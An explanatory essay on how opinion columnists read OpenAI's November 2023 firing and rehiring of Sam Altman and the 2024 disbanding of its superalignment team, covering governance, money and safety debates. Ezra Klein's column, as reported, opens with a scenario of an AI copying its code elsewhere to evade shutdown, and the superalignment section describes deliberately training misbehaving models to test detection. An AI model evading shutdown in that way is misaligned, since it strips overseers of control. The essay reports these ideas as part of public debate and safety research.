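# How Opinion Columnists Read OpenAI's 2023 Board Crisis and 2024 Safety-Team Departures

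## What happened at OpenAI in November 2023 and May 2024

OpenAI is the San Francisco company that released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. On 17 November 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled it fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. Five days later, the board agreed to take him back. In May 2024, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who together led the company's team researching how to control AI smarter than people, resigned within hours of each other. By the end of that week, OpenAI had disbanded the team.

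Columnists read both episodes as a conflict between safety and commerce, but agreed on little else. Some thought the people who warn of AI catastrophe had discredited themselves by firing a popular chief executive and failing to say why. Others thought the speed of his return, and the departures that followed, made the warnings easier to believe. Most of these writers assumed readers knew how OpenAI worked, who its directors were and what happened on which day.

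### A charity in charge of a company

Altman, Elon Musk and several other technology figures founded OpenAI in December 2015. They made it a nonprofit so that safety would come ahead of revenue. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", a definition VentureBeat quoted a few days before the firing. No such system existed in 2023, and many researchers doubted that one was near.

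In March 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced that it had created a for-profit arm to raise the billions of dollars it would need for computing and staff. Investors and employees could hold shares in this arm, but their returns were capped. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they had put in, and everything above that belonged to the nonprofit. The company expected to set lower caps for later investors.

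The nonprofit's board kept control. Only a minority of directors could own a stake in the for-profit arm, and only directors without a stake could vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Investors and employees had to sign an agreement that the mission came first, even if they lost some or all of their money. A big purple box at the top of the paperwork highlighted this.

Microsoft invested on these terms, putting in $1 billion soon after the change and announcing $10 billion more in early 2023. By the time of the firing, Capital Brief put the total at $13 billion. News accounts, including *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, usually put Microsoft's share of the for-profit arm at 49 percent. When the two companies later revised their deal, OpenAI said Microsoft had previously held 32.5 percent on an "as-converted" basis, excluding the effect of recent funding rounds. The investment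 gave Microsoft no seat on the board. Its licence also covered only technology short of AGI, and the nonprofit's directors would decide when OpenAI had reached AGI.

Before anyone was fired, Anthony Casey, a law professor at the University of Chicago, had identified the weak point in OpenAI's structure. He told VentureBeat that nonprofits that own companies tend to own them entirely, so there is no minority shareholder to object. OpenAI had a very large minority shareholder, whose interest in profit could conflict directly with the charity's purpose.

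The directors appointed the chief executive and could dismiss Altman from that post. Under bylaws that dated from January 2016, a majority could also remove any fellow director in writing, without warning or a formal meeting. Three directors (Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd) had left before November 2023, and the board had not filled their places. Six directors remained, so four votes were enough.

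Three of the six board members worked at OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, the president, who chaired the board; and Sutskever, the chief scientist. The outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The outsiders needed the support of one of Altman's colleagues to remove him, and Sutskever gave it.

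OpenAI has changed its structure since the columns of 2023 and 2024 were written. Under the plan announced on 28 October 2025 and described in OpenAI's *Our structure*, the charity is now the OpenAI Foundation and the company is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit business with a legal duty to advance a stated mission. The Foundation still appoints the company's directors. Shareholders now own ordinary stock without the old cap on returns. When the deal closed, the Foundation held about 26 percent and Microsoft about 27 percent.

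### Five days in November

Altman learned of his firing on a video call at about noon, California time, on Friday 17 November. Sutskever had scheduled the call the evening before. OpenAI (2023) announced the board's finding that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The directors gave no example. They named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive, and removed Brockman as chairman but asked him to stay on as president. He quit within hours, as Fortune (2023) reported, and three senior researchers also quit. The board told Microsoft shortly after Altman found out, and OpenAI's managers learned from the public announcement.

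On Saturday Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, tried to calm the staff. In a memo reported by Fortune (2023), he attributed Altman's firing to a breakdown in communication between Altman and the board, not to "malfeasance or anything related to our financial, business, safety, or security/privacy practices". Investors had begun pressing for Altman's return, and Altman and Brockman were already pitching a new company.

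Altman returned to the office on Sunday to negotiate, but the talks failed. Late that night the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch, who became OpenAI's third chief executive in three days. Shear wrote on X that the board had not removed Altman over "any specific disagreement on safety", and that he would not have taken the job without the board's support for selling OpenAI's models.

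Microsoft responded almost immediately. In *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella*, Nadella (2023) announced that Altman and Brockman, "together with colleagues", would join Microsoft to run a new AI research team. He posted this just before 3 a.m. on Monday in New York, according to OPB's *Ousted OpenAI leader Sam Altman joins Microsoft* (2023). Accounts differ on the date because it was still Sunday in California.

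The offer meant that OpenAI's employees could move to Microsoft, and on Monday 20 November they published a letter threatening to do so unless the directors resigned and brought Altman back. Early reports counted more than 500 signatures. The final count is usually given as 745 of about 770 employees, or about 97 percent, though The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reported 747 by the end of the day. Besides supporting Altman, the signatories complained to the directors that "you have never provided any written evidence", in a passage reproduced in InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*.

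Sutskever was among the signers, although he had cast one of the four votes and many people thought he was the ringleader. Fortune (2023) reported his regret and his promise to do everything he could to reunite the company. The night before, Brockman's wife Anna, whose wedding he had officiated, had begged him at the office to change his mind. His reversal left D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley holding out against nearly all of the company's employees and its largest investor.

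On Tuesday Altman negotiated with D'Angelo. Shear was reportedly telling people that he would not stay unless the board explained the firing to him in writing. Fortune (2023) reported that late that night in California, already Wednesday 22 November on the East Coast, OpenAI announced an "agreement in principle" for Altman to return. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chair of the board. Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him, and D'Angelo stayed.

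The settlement was only a partial victory for Altman, which is easy to miss in the columns. He and Brockman got their jobs back but not their board seats, and one of the directors who had voted to fire him stayed on the board. At the end of the month, Altman and Taylor confirmed to staff that Microsoft would have a nonvoting observer at board meetings and that a board committee would oversee an independent review of what had happened. In December the committee, made up of Taylor and Summers, chose the law firm WilmerHale to conduct the review. Altman rejoined the board when the review ended in March 2024.

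| Date | Directors of the nonprofit |
|---|---|
| Before 17 November 2023 | Greg Brockman (chair), Sam Altman, Ilya Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley, Helen Toner |
| 17 to 21 November 2023 | Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley, Toner |
| From the deal of 22 November 2023 | Bret Taylor (chair), Larry Summers, D'Angelo |
| From March 2024 | Taylor (chair), Summers, D'Angelo, Altman, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman, Fidji Simo |

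### What nobody outside knew

The directors did not tell the public what Altman had been less than candid about. On the day he returned, The Christian Science Monitor's *What turmoil over a CEO tells us about the future of AI* said the full details were still unknown. The only explanation in *The interested normie's guide to OpenAI drama*, from the newsletter Read Max, was "vague miscommunications and incompatibilities" over speed and commercialization.

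By Monday, OPB was attributing the firing to an "apparent rift" over how to balance safety against releasing powerful new tools. Lightcap and Shear had both denied something close to this, but neither was in a good position to know. Lightcap belonged to the management team that had learned of the firing from the announcement, and Shear arrived two days after the vote. The four people who did know gave no details. Sutskever told reporters that this was "the board doing its duty to the mission of the nonprofit", which could equally describe a dispute over safety or one over honesty.

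Much of the board's case came out years later. In May 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sutskever testified that he had spent about a year gathering evidence for the directors about what he called a "consistent pattern of lying" by Altman, according to RTÉ. Columnists writing in Thanksgiving week of 2023 had only one sentence from the board, two second-hand denials, and their existing views of the people involved.

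### Doomers, accelerationists and effective altruists

The columnists' existing beliefs came with their own terms. AI safety is work to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, which in the columns usually means catastrophic harm. A doomer thinks advanced AI may well kill or disempower humanity. The word is mostly dismissive, and few people use it for themselves. An accelerationist wants AI developed as fast as possible and sees caution as the larger danger.

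Effective altruism, or EA, is a movement that tries to do the most good by using evidence and calculation, and part of it prioritizes preventing an AI catastrophe. It had a bad reputation in November 2023. Weeks earlier, a jury had convicted its most famous donor, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud. The board's links to the movement therefore affected how people interpreted the firing. Days before the vote, VentureBeat reported that D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner all had ties to EA, and that Open Philanthropy, a funder close to the movement, had granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that none of the directors was an effective altruist, and that the outside directors' dealings with the movement concerned AI safety.

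The denial made little difference on social media. Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, blamed "some EA, decel, AI safety coup" for destroying $80 billion of value. ("Decel" is short for decelerationist, someone who wants AI slowed down.) Armstrong was treating three overlapping groups as one. Many people who work on AI safety are not effective altruists, and many who want safer systems do not want slower progress.

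The labels "accelerationist" and "doomer" fit OpenAI especially badly. Read Max pointed out that the company was trying to build AGI before anyone else, which an accelerationist would want, while its leaders thought AGI might destroy the world, as doomers do. Sutskever held both views. He led staff in chants of "Feel the AGI!" at a holiday party and, at a leadership retreat, burned a wooden effigy representing an AI with the wrong goals.

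### The superalignment team and the departures of 2024

OpenAI had promised resources to address Sutskever's worry. On 5 July 2023, four months before the firing, he and Leike launched a team to work on what they called superalignment. Alignment means getting an AI system to do what people intend, and superalignment means doing this for systems much smarter than any person.

In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Leike and Sutskever explained why existing methods would fail for superintelligent AI. The company aligned its models partly by having people judge their answers, and people cannot reliably judge the work of an AI far smarter than they are. They wrote that superintelligence might arrive within the decade and could lead to "the disempowerment of humanity or even human extinction". They planned to build an AI roughly as good as a human alignment researcher, give it vast computing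 power, and use it to help align stronger systems. Other AI systems would help people check its work. The team would also deliberately train some models to misbehave, to see whether its tests detected them. Leike and Sutskever gave themselves four years to solve the problem.

OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute is processing power, which is scarce in AI research. The pledge covered a fifth of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so its share of the company's total would shrink as OpenAI bought more. About six people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that the team never received the promised compute.

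Safety staff began to leave early in 2024, and Hetzner (2024) gives the sequence in *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues*. William Saunders left first. Daniel Kokotajlo followed in April, saying he had lost confidence in the company. OpenAI had also reportedly fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the superalignment team, for leaking information. On 14 May, Sutskever announced that he was leaving, and Leike followed within hours, posting "I resigned".

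Sutskever, who had hardly appeared in public since November, praised Altman, Brockman and Murati when he left and wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial". Leike, who also left, waited until Friday and then publicly criticised the company's priorities. That same day, Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) reported that the superalignment team was gone. OpenAI said the change had begun weeks earlier and would integrate the work more deeply with its other research. Altman and Brockman replied to Leike that they took the risks seriously and were willing to delay releases over safety.

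The departures looked sudden to outsiders. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, posted on 15 May that four safety-focused people had left "over the last week or so", although Saunders and Kokotajlo had gone well before that. The other two, who led OpenAI's long-term safety work, left at an awkward time for the company, in the same week that it had demonstrated GPT-4o, a model with a voice so lifelike that people compared it to the film *Her*.

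### Who was writing, and in what part of the paper

Newspapers separate reporting from opinion, and the difference affects how much weight a judgement on OpenAI should carry. A news report sets out what happened and who said so. A column is a signed opinion piece by a regular writer. An op-ed is also signed, but its author comes from outside the publication and may have a stake in the subject. An editorial is unsigned and gives the publication's own view.

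Kevin Roose, then at the New York Times, is the writer most easily mistaken for an opinion columnist. He wrote a technology column that ran outside the opinion section, which was a separate department. He could interpret the firing and say who had won, but he did so as a journalist covering the industry. He had been a columnist there since 2017, according to *Tech columnist Roose departing NY Times* (Roush, 2026), which announced that he would leave in August 2026. He now writes for The Atlantic.

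## November 2023: columns that said money had beaten caution

Most columnists who wrote in the week of Altman's return thought that investors had beaten the people who worried about AI. At least one journalist reached that conclusion hours before OpenAI announced the deal to bring Altman back. Maria Aspan's feature for Fortune, *The OpenAI meltdown shows that when nonprofits and for-profits clash* (2023), came out on 21 November with a headline that ended "the one with the money usually wins".

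Some of these writers took seriously the idea that AI might destroy humanity, and others thought it was science fiction. Several were sorry to see the board lose, although their own worries about AI were quite different from the board's.

### Roose's two visions of AI

Kevin Roose made this argument most clearly in a New York Times column, *A.I. Belongs to the Capitalists Now*, which the website Portside reprinted. He thought the fight was above all between two ideas of what AI is, though he granted that the five days could also be described as a boardroom drama or a clash between people who wanted AI to move faster and people who wanted it to slow down.

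In the first, AI is a tool like the steam engine, electricity and the personal computer, and it could bring prosperity and make businesses a great deal of money if people put it to the right uses. In the second, AI is "something closer to an alien life form", a leviathan that engineers are summoning out of the mathematics of neural networks. People must restrain it and release it with extreme caution, or it may take over and kill everyone. Roose wrote of the outcome, "Team Capitalism won. Team Leviathan lost."

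He wrote that Sutskever, Toner and McCauley, who all lost their board seats, were typical of the people who thought hard about AI a decade earlier: academics, futurists and computer scientists who regarded the technology with fear and awe. When OpenAI began in 2015, many in the industry considered protecting AI from the market a top priority. For that reason, he wrote, OpenAI put a charity in charge and kept it there after adding a for-profit arm in 2019.

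Roose argued that by 2023 powerful AI was no longer a thought experiment. Millions of people used products like ChatGPT every day, the largest technology companies were racing to build stronger systems, and businesses were spending billions hoping to cut labour costs. He concluded that the board's defeat was "perhaps" inevitable, because a technology that might start a new industrial revolution was unlikely to stay for long under people who wanted to slow it down, "not when so much money was at stake".

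Roose thought the new directors were the kind of people one would expect to oversee a big business. Taylor was a dealmaker who had chaired Twitter's board during its sale to Elon Musk. Summers was "the Ur-capitalist", an economist who considered technological change a net good. In Roose's view, cautious people might still join the board, but they would have no veto and could not shut the company down in an instant. That was good news for Microsoft and for the thousands of businesses that relied on OpenAI's models. He saw a few traces of the older attitude, which he called "the last vestiges of the old era", in places such as Anthropic, a rival that former OpenAI employees had set up as a public benefit corporation.

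Roose called Team Leviathan's worries about AI "theoretical" and treated them as out of fashion, but he never said whether they were right. He slightly overstated how much the settlement changed who governs AI. It replaced most of the directors but left the nonprofit in control of the company, so a majority of the new board could still dismiss Altman. Roose was in effect predicting that people like Taylor and Summers would not want to dismiss him. He also noted that D'Angelo had kept his seat but did not consider which team D'Angelo belonged to, although D'Angelo had voted to fire Altman.

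Mathew Ingram was more careful a week later in Columbia Journalism Review's *What the chaos at OpenAI says about the future of the industry* (2023). He wrote that Altman's return was "not an all-out victory", since Altman and Brockman had lost their board seats and faced an investigation. Ingram still thought those who wanted to develop AI faster had won. He quoted the technology analyst Benedict Evans, who wrote that the drama "came from trying to slow down AI, and instead it will accelerate it".

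### How the money won

Charlie Warzel of The Atlantic wrote, "The money always wins." He called Altman's return the triumph of "a Bay Area operator and dealmaker" over OpenAI's charter. Much of Microsoft's investment was reportedly computing power instead of cash, and Warzel thought Microsoft had used it as leverage to reopen the negotiations. Microsoft then offered Altman a job, so it could not lose. Either he went back to OpenAI and Microsoft kept its access to the technology, or Microsoft absorbed the company.

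Warzel had suspected something like this from the first weekend. In a post that fromjason.xyz's *My precious* (2023) reproduced, he wondered whether people "laser focused on the doomer elements of AI" had thought through the financial consequences. They had fired the industry's figurehead and angered a company that had invested $10 billion. His complaint was about tactics, and it would hold whether or not they were right about the dangers of AI.

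Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, suggested in *OpenAI's Misalignment and Microsoft's Gain* that Microsoft had in effect bought OpenAI for nothing. He was writing when Altman still seemed to be moving to Microsoft. Thompson pointed out that Microsoft already had a perpetual licence to everything OpenAI had made short of AGI, including the source code and the model weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model. Microsoft lacked only the people who knew how to use them, and OpenAI depended on Microsoft for money and computing.

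The employees had money at stake too. Fortune (2023) reported that Thrive Capital, a venture capital firm, had offered to buy their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The offer was due to close in early December, and Thrive had not yet wired the money. Without Altman, the deal was "as good as dead". An employee could therefore want Altman back without holding any particular view about the future of AI.

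Brian Merchant, then the technology columnist of the Los Angeles Times, concluded from the week that companies will always override safety concerns. His conclusion did not depend on believing in an AI apocalypse. Earlier in 2023, he had argued that talk of AI's terrifying power helped the companies selling it.

The angriest opinion piece was Scientific American's *OpenAI's Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity*. Its writer thought the nonprofit had been "defanged by a conspiracy of extremely rich people" and called the outcome a resounding victory for accelerationists. "Conspiracy" is too strong, because investors lobbied for Altman more or less in public, and the writer admitted that nobody knew why the board had fired him. The writer said little about extinction and feared instead that OpenAI would now chase revenue and users without caring whether its products got any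 better, even as it sold them into critical fields such as the life sciences.

Katharina Pistor, a professor of comparative law at Columbia University, made the most developed argument of the group in *In AI, Capital Wins Again*, published by Project Syndicate. She started with OpenAI's need for cash. The charity had hoped to raise $1 billion in donations but got only $130 million in three years, so it turned to private capital and tried to protect its mission through its legal structure. Outside investors got no formal control and were warned that they could lose everything.

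Pistor explained why none of this restrained Microsoft. The warning might put off an investor who wanted dividends, but Microsoft cared more about OpenAI's products and the people who built them. It could get both by hiring Altman and anyone willing to follow him. She thought that Altman now owed Microsoft his job and that Microsoft would be "calling the shots" whatever the organization chart showed.

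She then placed the episode in a longer history in which capital "usually wins out". Larry Fink, the head of the asset manager BlackRock, predicted a "tectonic shift" towards sustainable investment in 2022 but soon retreated from it. Banks have state backing and have grown so large that no central bank can refuse to rescue them. Pistor argued that if states cannot control capital, a small charity with a few well-meaning directors had no chance of doing so.

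Of all these writers, Pistor came closest to sharing the board's fear. She compared AGI to Frankenstein's monster, wrote that "our creation might destroy us", and gave the directors credit for trying to prevent it. But she assumed the danger without arguing for it, and left open whether anyone would ever build AGI.

### Sorry for the board, for other reasons

Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, two MIT professors, also regretted the board's defeat. In *OpenAI's drama marks a new and scary era in artificial intelligence*, a Los Angeles Times op-ed of 29 November 2023, they wrote that Altman's return confirmed that AI was in the hands of people who cared only about speed and profits. They admitted that the public might never learn what had happened on 17 November, but thought the most likely explanation was that some directors were troubled by Altman's commercial emphasis and the rush to build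 more powerful models.

Acemoglu and Johnson found it "encouraging" that anyone in Silicon Valley still worried about guardrails, because digital technology had already done "plenty of damage to jobs, wages and democracy". They cited teenagers' mental health and social media companies that had fanned hatred to sell advertisements. Their column did not mention human extinction. They sided with the board because they wanted somebody to slow the industry down, and the directors had apparently tried.

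Acemoglu and Johnson ended their column with H. G. Wells's novel *The Shape of Things to Come*, in which aerial bombing nearly destroys civilization and the elite that controls aviation then imposes peace on the world. They thought Wells was right about the dangers of unrestrained technology, but found his dictatorship of the elite as disturbing now as it was in the heyday of European fascism. They meant this as a warning about technology executives, but it also applies to the old board, whose six unelected members were supposed to decide, on behalf of all humanity, when AGI had arrived and what to do about it.

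Ann Skeet, who directs work on leadership ethics at the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, defended the directors on the narrowest ground in her Fortune commentary, *OpenAI's board might have been dysfunctional–but they made the right choice* (2023). She argued that a charity's directors have a special duty to see that it carries out its mission, so they have cause to act if they think the chief executive is failing that mission. If OpenAI's mission of making AGI benefit everyone called for going slowly, that was a proper goal even if investors hated it.

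The argument that a board has a duty to act when its chief executive betrays the mission does not depend on AI being dangerous, and would apply equally to the trustees of a museum. To justify firing Altman, it also needs evidence that he betrayed the mission, which nobody outside the board had. Skeet conceded that "We still don't know in what way Altman was not straightforward". She also said the board had a duty to look after the organization's assets, and observed that OpenAI could do no research if most of its staff quit. By that standard the board did badly. She also criticized Altman, who was trying to start two other companies, and thought Toner should have resigned before publishing a paper that seemed to criticize OpenAI's approach to safety and praise a competitor's.

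### The fear as science fiction

Two writers thought the board's defeat was predictable and its fear mistaken. In *OpenAI has executed its turbulent priests* (2023), Will Dunn of the New Statesman compared the directors to priests who had forgotten that their role was to bless the powerful, not give them orders. He likened them to Thomas Becket and Thomas More, who both died for defying their kings. OpenAI had advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation", but Microsoft had not invested its $13 billion in that spirit, and Dunn concluded that "the money was always going to win".

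Dunn wanted governments to regulate AI companies, because he thought the sums involved were too large for them ever to regulate themselves. But he dismissed the danger that OpenAI's founders had in mind. He complained that Britain had wasted its chance to lead on regulation by worrying about "the science fiction of self-aware super-intelligence".

Dunn misdescribed part of what he dismissed. He thought the board existed to decide when the machine was sentient and to make sure that the new consciousness was moral. But OpenAI defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, and a system could meet that definition without feeling anything. Gary Marcus, who knew some of the former directors, also told Dunn that the board's statement suggested alarm about Altman's urge to expand more than about a new superintelligence.

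A columnist for New York magazine gave fuller reasons, arguing that whoever supplies the billions an AI company needs will have more real authority than a board with only formal power. The columnist also thought the directors were wrong about the danger they were guarding against. A program that imitates human speech well, the columnist argued, gives no reason to expect a machine that outperforms people at most work any time soon. Even a superintelligent program might stay obedient, since it would depend on people to maintain the electricity and supply chains that keep it running. The columnist attributed the fear of extinction more to "science fiction and millenarian theology" than to evidence. The argument about imitating speech was based on the language models of 2023, and it assumes that later systems would resemble them.

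### Brooks leaves it open

David Brooks, an opinion columnist at the New York Times, declined to say whether money or caution had won. In *The fight for the soul of AI* (2023), which the Oman Observer reprinted, he called OpenAI "a fruitful contradiction", a for-profit company under a nonprofit board, with a culture somewhere in between. Many of its people wanted to make discoveries like scientists, ship products like capitalists and keep everyone safe, all at once. Brooks asked whether one organization, or one person, could keep doing all three. He quoted Warzel's line about money but framed it as a question.

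Brooks had visited OpenAI's offices in May 2023 and liked what he found. Many of the staff had joined when it was an obscure research lab, and one product manager's parents could not understand why she was leaving Google for it. A researcher who had helped create the image generator DALL-E 2 remembered feeling mostly apprehensive on release day about whether the team had got the safety right. Still, Brooks told himself, "This isn't going to last", because there was too much money around. Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told Brooks that he lost sleep over how to keep the company's sense of mission as it grew.

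Brooks thought it "literally unknowable whether this technology is leading us to heaven or hell". He found the investor Marc Andreessen's optimism and Marcus's pessimism equally persuasive, and admitted that his own view changed with his mood. Uncertainty between such extremes is a good reason for caution, and Brooks seems to have felt this, because he ended by writing that the "literal safety of the world" depended on what Altman did next.

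### What a lost power struggle can prove

These columns make a good case that a charity's legal control over an AI company is weak when another company supplies its computers, holds a licence to its technology and can hire away its staff. Their prediction that caution would fade at least fits Fortune's (2026) finding that OpenAI later removed every reference to safety from the mission statement in its tax filings.

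The words "always" and "inevitable" are harder to defend. Capital won in both of the other cases Pistor offered, but the New York columnist, while making a different point, listed cases where it lost. Countries have banned the gases that damage the ozone layer, and nobody runs a business cloning exceptional people. Rules and norms that reached well beyond a single company held those technologies back. These cases fit Dunn's view that regulation has to come from outside, but they mean that money beats only some kinds of restraint.

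The board also lost because the directors refused to explain themselves and Sutskever changed sides. If the directors had published a convincing case in the first two days, they might have kept part of the staff, though nobody can know. Ezra Klein, Roose's colleague at the Times, was more interested in whether any board could stop such a company.

The board's defeat is almost no evidence about whether AI is dangerous, because it was about equally likely either way. Whether or not Sutskever was right that AI could disempower humanity, Microsoft would have had its licence, the employees would have had shares to sell, and Altman would probably have been back by Wednesday.

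The New York columnist came closest to missing this point. The columnist suggested that the threat of a murderous AI was not "sufficiently menacing" to save OpenAI's founding ideals, perhaps because there was so little evidence for it. But people often fail to act on dangers that are well supported by evidence. In Pistor's BlackRock example, Fink's retreat from sustainable investing does not show that the climate has stopped warming.

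A better argument for reading something into the result is that nearly all of OpenAI's employees, who knew the technology far better than any columnist did, signed the letter asking for Altman back. They might not have signed if they thought he was leading them towards catastrophe. This should count for a little, but not much, because the signers stood to lose a great deal of money and the letter was largely about the board's conduct. Even an employee who was terrified of AI could have signed in good conscience, since the alternative was for most of the staff to do the same work at Microsoft, without a charity in charge.

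Many pessimists predict both that very capable AI could be dangerous and that companies will build it anyway, because any company that stops will fall behind its competitors. The five days in November gave some evidence for the second prediction and none about the first. A reader who thought the leviathan was real should therefore have come away from Roose's column more worried.

### Altman had warned of extinction too

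Roose's division into two teams also only works if Altman belonged to the side that was not afraid, but in public he had been one of the most prominent people raising the alarm. Timothy B. Lee pointed out during the crisis, in Understanding AI's *Firing Sam Altman hasn't worked out for OpenAI's board*, that Altman and Musk had both expressed grave concerns about AI before founding the company. In March 2023, Fortune (2023) reported that Altman was worried about large-scale disinformation and cyberattacks, and that he warned other developers would not put safety limits on their systems. Two months later, he and Sutskever signed a one-sentence statement from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Altman spent part of that year touring the world to warn governments about the technology's "existential dangers", according to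 a Wired report that the security site HITB carried as *Sam Altman's Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse*.

Altman and the man who cast the deciding vote to fire him had both signed the same statement about the risk of extinction from AI. The usual way of dividing the AI debate does not separate them either. Ingram described two schools, one around Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google so that he could warn about AI's dangers, and one around Yann LeCun of Meta, who thinks such warnings are overdone. Altman's public statements about the size of the danger put him with Hinton, but he behaved much more like an accelerationist when deciding how fast to build.

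People can hold both positions without contradiction. Someone who expects less careful developers to build dangerous AI has a reason to get there first. *A tale of two camps*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, quotes an Atlantic article in which Karen Hao and Warzel described the split inside OpenAI before Altman's return. One camp was energized by "rapid commercialization", and the other thought humanity must control AI with extreme caution. They disagreed about pace and about who should be in control. Brooks's description of people who want incompatible things at the same time fits Altman better than Roose's description of two teams.

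Altman may not have meant his warnings. Tech Policy Press noted that talk of a firing over dangerous breakthroughs was "a marketing boost" for OpenAI, since it made the products seem both powerful and fearsome. Critics were still accusing him of insincerity in 2026, when a campaigner complained in Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* that Altman was calling for slower development while "allegedly firing the very people hired to keep us safe". But even if Altman was insincere, his victory did not vindicate the view that AI is only a tool, because he had spent the year telling people that it was more than that.

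Almost all of these columnists also assumed that the board had fired Altman out of caution. Sutskever had given them some reason to think so. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* reports that he suggested to staff that the firing was necessary "to make sure that OpenAI builds AGI that benefits all of humanity". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz later concluded, in *OpenAI #12*, that the safety explanation was a false story spread largely by Altman's allies. If he is right, and the directors acted because they thought Altman was misleading them, then money defeated an attempt to hold a chief executive to account in November 2023.

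## November 2023: columns that said no one could stop an AI company

Ezra Klein, a New York Times opinion columnist, published *The Unsettling Lesson of the OpenAI Mess* on 22 November 2023, the day OpenAI announced Altman's return. While Roose had asked which of two visions of AI had won, Klein asked whether anyone could have stopped OpenAI if it had needed stopping, and he thought no one could have. Picciano (2023) reprinted the whole column in *Ezra Klein on AI*.

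### The button that did nothing

Klein opened with an old story from science fiction and AI research. Engineers build a powerful AI and are thrilled with it, then terrified. When they try to shut it down, they learn that it has already copied its code elsewhere, "perhaps everywhere".

He described OpenAI as an attempt to make sure someone could shut AI down. Its founders thought AI was too powerful to leave to companies that wanted profit or states that wanted power, and the charity's board was supposed to be able to "push the off button". The board used that power when it fired Altman.

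Nadella could not overrule the directors, but his job offer made the staff's threat to resign believable, so the directors were in charge of a company that might soon have no staff. The vote to fire Altman was legally valid, but Klein wrote that Nadella had the power "to render the action hollow" and that the business had shown it "can just reconstitute itself elsewhere".

Klein thought AI development would have mostly continued even if the directors had held out and OpenAI had collapsed. Google, Meta, Anthropic and Inflection had all built language models similar to GPT-4 and had similar plans for making money from them.

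He ended by doubting that people could shut AI systems down "if they begin to slip out of our control". The events of November 2023 don't support a claim that broad. The directors fired the head of an AI company, which tested whether a board could do so against the wishes of the company's staff and largest investor. Nobody tried to shut down an AI system, and the directors did not order anyone to halt a training run or delete a model.

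"I don't know whether the board was right to fire Altman," Klein wrote, adding that it had made no public case that would justify the decision. His argument doesn't require one, because Microsoft had the same reasons to hire Altman whether he was a danger or had done nothing wrong. Skeet's argument, by contrast, holds only if the directors judged the mission correctly.

But Klein's neutrality weakens his argument. If the board was wrong, the staff and investors reversed a bad decision by four people who would not explain it, and most people would want a company to have some way of doing that. The episode is alarming only if the same people would also have reversed a good decision, which Klein assumed without arguing for it.

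### Legal authority and practical leverage

Klein was describing a gap between legal authority, the right to decide, and practical leverage, the ability to make a decision pointless by withholding something the company needs. Matt Levine, the finance columnist at Bloomberg Opinion, had described the same gap two days earlier, in a passage that Aspan quoted. "The board has all the governance rights, and the investors have none," he wrote. "But they have the money." The directors could keep controlling OpenAI's legal entities forever, he argued, but if everyone left for Microsoft, "what is the point of continuing to control OpenAI?"

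Levine also imagined the board winning. In a hypothetical that Willison (2023) quoted, OpenAI builds a benign superintelligence, sends the investors a cheque for their capped return and says "bye". The investors wail, but they agreed to the terms and have no legal recourse. The joke depends on OpenAI no longer needing anybody's money. Until then, the board's rights gave it much less power than they appeared to.

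Timothy B. Lee explained in Understanding AI how OpenAI grew dependent on Microsoft. OpenAI was nominally free to spend Microsoft's first $1 billion as it saw fit. It then hired more people and trained larger models, so it always needed another round of funding, and each round gave Microsoft more influence. In *No one person should be trusted here*, Marcus quoted an analysis that called the structure "basically a time bomb" from the moment Altman made the 2019 deal, because one company was supplying most of the cash and computing power.

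Ben Thompson of Stratechery thought the directors were doing their job, since their duty was to the mission and they were entitled to fire a chief executive they believed was failing it. He wrote that the directors had no leverage because OpenAI was not a for-profit company with enough capital to be independent. Thompson, who opposes both AI doomers and calls for regulation, concluded that a for-profit corporation is the right way to organize a company. A for-profit structure would have solved OpenAI's money problem, but it would not have produced a board willing to give up money for safety, which was the reason for having this one.

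*The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, an article on Columbia Law School's blog, pointed out that investors in the for-profit arm had accepted the charity's control. The staff were a separate problem, because they could resign even if they accepted the board's authority.

The next day Levine argued in *OpenAI: Nonprofit governance* that OpenAI was bound to have this conflict. It wanted to be first to build AGI, but only if it could do so safely. To be first, it had to hire exceptionally driven researchers, who are usually keener on AI than the mission calls for. People who are very nervous about AGI probably won't be the first to build it. So the board has to hire the enthusiasts, watch them, and destroy their work if it turns out to be unsafe, because the staff "will be too conflicted to destroy it".

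Levine did not think this made the directors right. He guessed he would bet on staff who understood AI but liked building it over outsiders who were more sceptical. He also thought destroying OpenAI would do little to prevent a rogue AI, since competitors would "gleefully hire the staff".

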